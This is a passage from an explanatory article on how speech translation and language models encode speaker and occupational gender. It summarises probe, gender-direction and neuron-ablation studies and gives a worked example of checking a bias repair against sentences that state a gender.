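The researchers also hid the parts of the recording that most affected the choice of gender. Hiding between 1 and 20 percent of these parts reversed the gender in 37 to 47 percent of the examples, which is causal evidence that the models use the recording to choose a gender. In the more accurate model, hiding them reversed 52 to 67 percent of the feminine forms but only 19 to 25 percent of the masculine ones. The model seems to use the masculine by default and the feminine only when the recording supports it. Where the gender reversed, the most influential word was often "I", so the model seems to use this reference to the speaker much as a text translation system uses "she".

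*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) uses probes, which are small separate classifiers that learn to predict something, here the speaker's gender, from the numbers inside a model. If a probe succeeds, the model's internal state contains that information. The table shows averages for translation into Spanish, French and Italian.

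| System | Probe's F1 score | Women's forms correct | Men's forms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder model trained only on speech translation | 95 | 79% | 92% |
| ZeroSwot | 61 | 51% | 75% |
| SeamlessM4T | 54 | 14% | 90% |

The better the probe could identify the speaker's gender, the more often the system chose the right form. The relation was almost perfect (R² = 0.99), but it comes from only three systems, which also differ in design and training. In ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, a component called an adapter converts the encoded speech into a form that a text translation model can process, and much of the gender information disappears in this step. In ZeroSwot, the probe scored 90 before the adapter and 61 after it. A causal test would change only the adapter and check whether the translations improved.

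A probe can also find information that the model never uses, as Fucci and colleagues acknowledge. The attention weights that Manna and colleagues measured have a similar limitation. For the encoder-decoder model, there is also causal evidence, because hiding parts of the recording reversed many of its feminine forms. Neither team recommends inferring gender from voices as a general practice, since a person's voice may not match their gender.

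### A gender direction in a Dutch model

Probes can also show when a model learns to distinguish gender, and whether a word such as "woman" changes how the model represents an occupation. For *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained the language model BERT from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a list of 768 numbers that depend on the surrounding words.

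At each checkpoint, the researchers collected these lists for gendered words such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother) and trained a classifier to find the boundary that best separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to this boundary is the gender direction. Projecting a word onto it means measuring how far the word lies along that direction:

gender score = w · x

Here x is the word's list of numbers and w is the gender direction. A positive score is on the male side and a negative score is on the female side.

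The classifier started at chance level, reached 68 percent accuracy by the end of the second pass through the books, and levelled off above 92 percent after about twenty passes. The most informative of its 768 input numbers gave 77 percent accuracy by itself, but leaving it out barely affected the result. A researcher therefore couldn't remove gender from this model by deleting one number.

Klein and colleagues then projected occupations in sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They counted a projection as correct if it fell on the side of the person's stated gender, which happened in 82.5 percent of the stereotypical sentences and 43.7 percent of the anti-stereotypical ones. For women in men's occupations, the figure was 83 percent if the noun had a feminine ending, as in "directrice", but 9 percent if it had none, as in "directeur".

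Klein and colleagues interpret this as a male default that overrides the word "woman". The results for nouns without a feminine ending suggest that the occupation's own association mattered as well:

| Nouns without a feminine ending | On the male side after "man" | On the male side after "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Men's occupations | 93% | 91% |
| Women's occupations | 40% | 40% |

*The percentages follow from the published accuracies.*

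Whether the sentence was about a man or a woman made almost no difference to which side the occupations fell on. Even when the sentence said "man", 60 percent of the women's occupations were on the female side, whereas a male default alone would have put most of them on the male side. The table records only the side, so "woman" may have moved a noun towards the female side without pushing it across zero. Zero may also differ slightly from the classifier's actual boundary, because the score omits the constant that helps set it.

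Klein and colleagues point out that their results show only correlation, because they did not change the books or the model's internal state. They also looked only at the occupation noun, not at what the model would write. The model could still store the person's gender with the word "vrouw" and use it to predict a later "she". The gender direction also combines the effects of feminine endings with those of stereotypes, so it can't show how much each contributes.

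### Switching off neurons

If changing part of a model's internal state changes the output, that is evidence that the part contributes to the output. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) used this method to test whether a model handles stereotypes separately from factual gender, meaning gender stated by an explicit word such as "sister". It tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B on prompts such as "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't", where the next word could be "she" or "he". The stereotype prompts used occupations and also adjectives, including "gentle", "ambitious" and "stubborn".

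Veloso and Schütze first looked for the smallest circuits that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. A circuit is a small set of connections within the model that can do most of a task even when everything else is switched off. In Llama, the circuit for naming a gender from a stereotype also worked fully for naming it from a pronoun, as in "She identifies as". Circuits for factual gender also recovered most of the performance on stereotypes, so the two abilities share much of the same circuitry.

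They then switched off the 50 most important neurons (units that each output a single number) by setting them to zero. To find these neurons, they raised each neuron's value in small steps from zero to its normal level and added up how strongly the probability of the expected answer responded. They used the stereotype prompts for this, because someone trying to remove a stereotype would choose neurons that way. The table shows how Llama divided its probability among the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word such as "they" or "person".

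| Llama 3.1 8B | Stereotype prompts, before | 50 neurons off | Factual prompts, before | 50 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
| Neutral word | 3.4% | 29.2% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

The repair lowered the stereotypical answer by 21 points on the stereotype prompts, but it also lowered the correct answer by 12 points on the factual prompts. Anyone who tested only the stereotype prompts would miss the second drop and might consider the repair a success. Before the change, Llama ranked the correct gender highest for every factual prompt. Afterwards, it ranked the wrong gender highest for about 5 percent of them and a neutral word highest for another 5 percent.

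The stereotype also weakened less than it appears from the first row. Most of the probability lost by the stereotypical gender went to neutral words, and the opposite gender lost some too. Excluding neutral words, the stereotypical gender's share fell only from 70 to 66 percent, while the correct gender's share in the factual prompts fell from 93 to 87 percent. By this measure, the neurons chosen for their role in the stereotype mattered more for factual gender than for the stereotype.

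Neutral answers are reasonable for the stereotype prompts, which state no gender, but some of the shift may come from a more general loss of ability. In a separate test, Veloso and Schütze switched off only five neurons in OLMo and counted the kinds of words among its ten most likely continuations. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344, even though they don't fit after "isn't".

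Switching off 50 randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the damage depends on which neurons are switched off. Veloso and Schütze also switched off neurons that were important only for the stereotype prompts. This left factual gender intact but did not reduce the stereotype.

Setting a neuron to zero can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, which may itself cause damage. Veloso and Schütze therefore repeated the test with each neuron set to its average value, although this can also create unnatural states. The damage was milder in Llama, where the correct answer to the factual prompts fell by 3 points and the stereotypical answer by 6. It was severe in OLMo, where the correct answer fell from 90 to 58 percent and the stereotypical one only from 64 to 50 percent.

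These causal experiments show that the neurons contribute to both factual gender and stereotypes, but another method might still separate the two. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 80 stereotype prompts and 182 factual ones, all in English. They also combine adjectives with occupations, so we can't tell whether adjectives such as "nurturing" share as much of the model's inner workings with factual gender as occupations do.

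### Checking a repair on sentences that state a gender

A developer who reduces the influence of "bubbly" may also weaken the influence of "she". The additive model used earlier for the four-combination test shows how this can turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a system's default and the word "mechanic" together contribute −2 to the log-odds of a feminine form. "She" adds 4 and "he" subtracts 4, while "bubbly" adds 0.8 and "grizzled" subtracts 0.8. The system gets all four combinations right. Now suppose a repair halves the effects of the pronoun and the adjective but leaves the rest unchanged.

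| Sentence about the mechanic | Before the repair | After the repair | Form written after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| bubbly, she | +2.8 | +0.4 | feminine |
| grizzled, she | +1.2 | −0.4 | masculine (wrong) |
| bubbly, he | −5.2 | −3.6 | masculine |
| grizzled, he | −6.8 | −4.4 | masculine |

The repair has halved the adjective's effect, which would look like progress in a test on ambiguous sentences. But the system now makes the grizzled mechanic a man even though the sentence uses "she". The adjective had some influence before the repair but never determined the gender, as it now does whenever the pronoun is "she".

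Developers should therefore run the four-combination test before and after a repair and report the effects of the pronoun and the adjective separately. They should also report neutral answers in a separate column. The test should include sentences in which a noun such as "mother" or "brother" states the gender, because a repair could preserve the model's use of pronouns but damage its use of these nouns. The same checks apply to repairs that change the training data, especially those that swap pronouns but leave words such as "father" and "Mr." unchanged.
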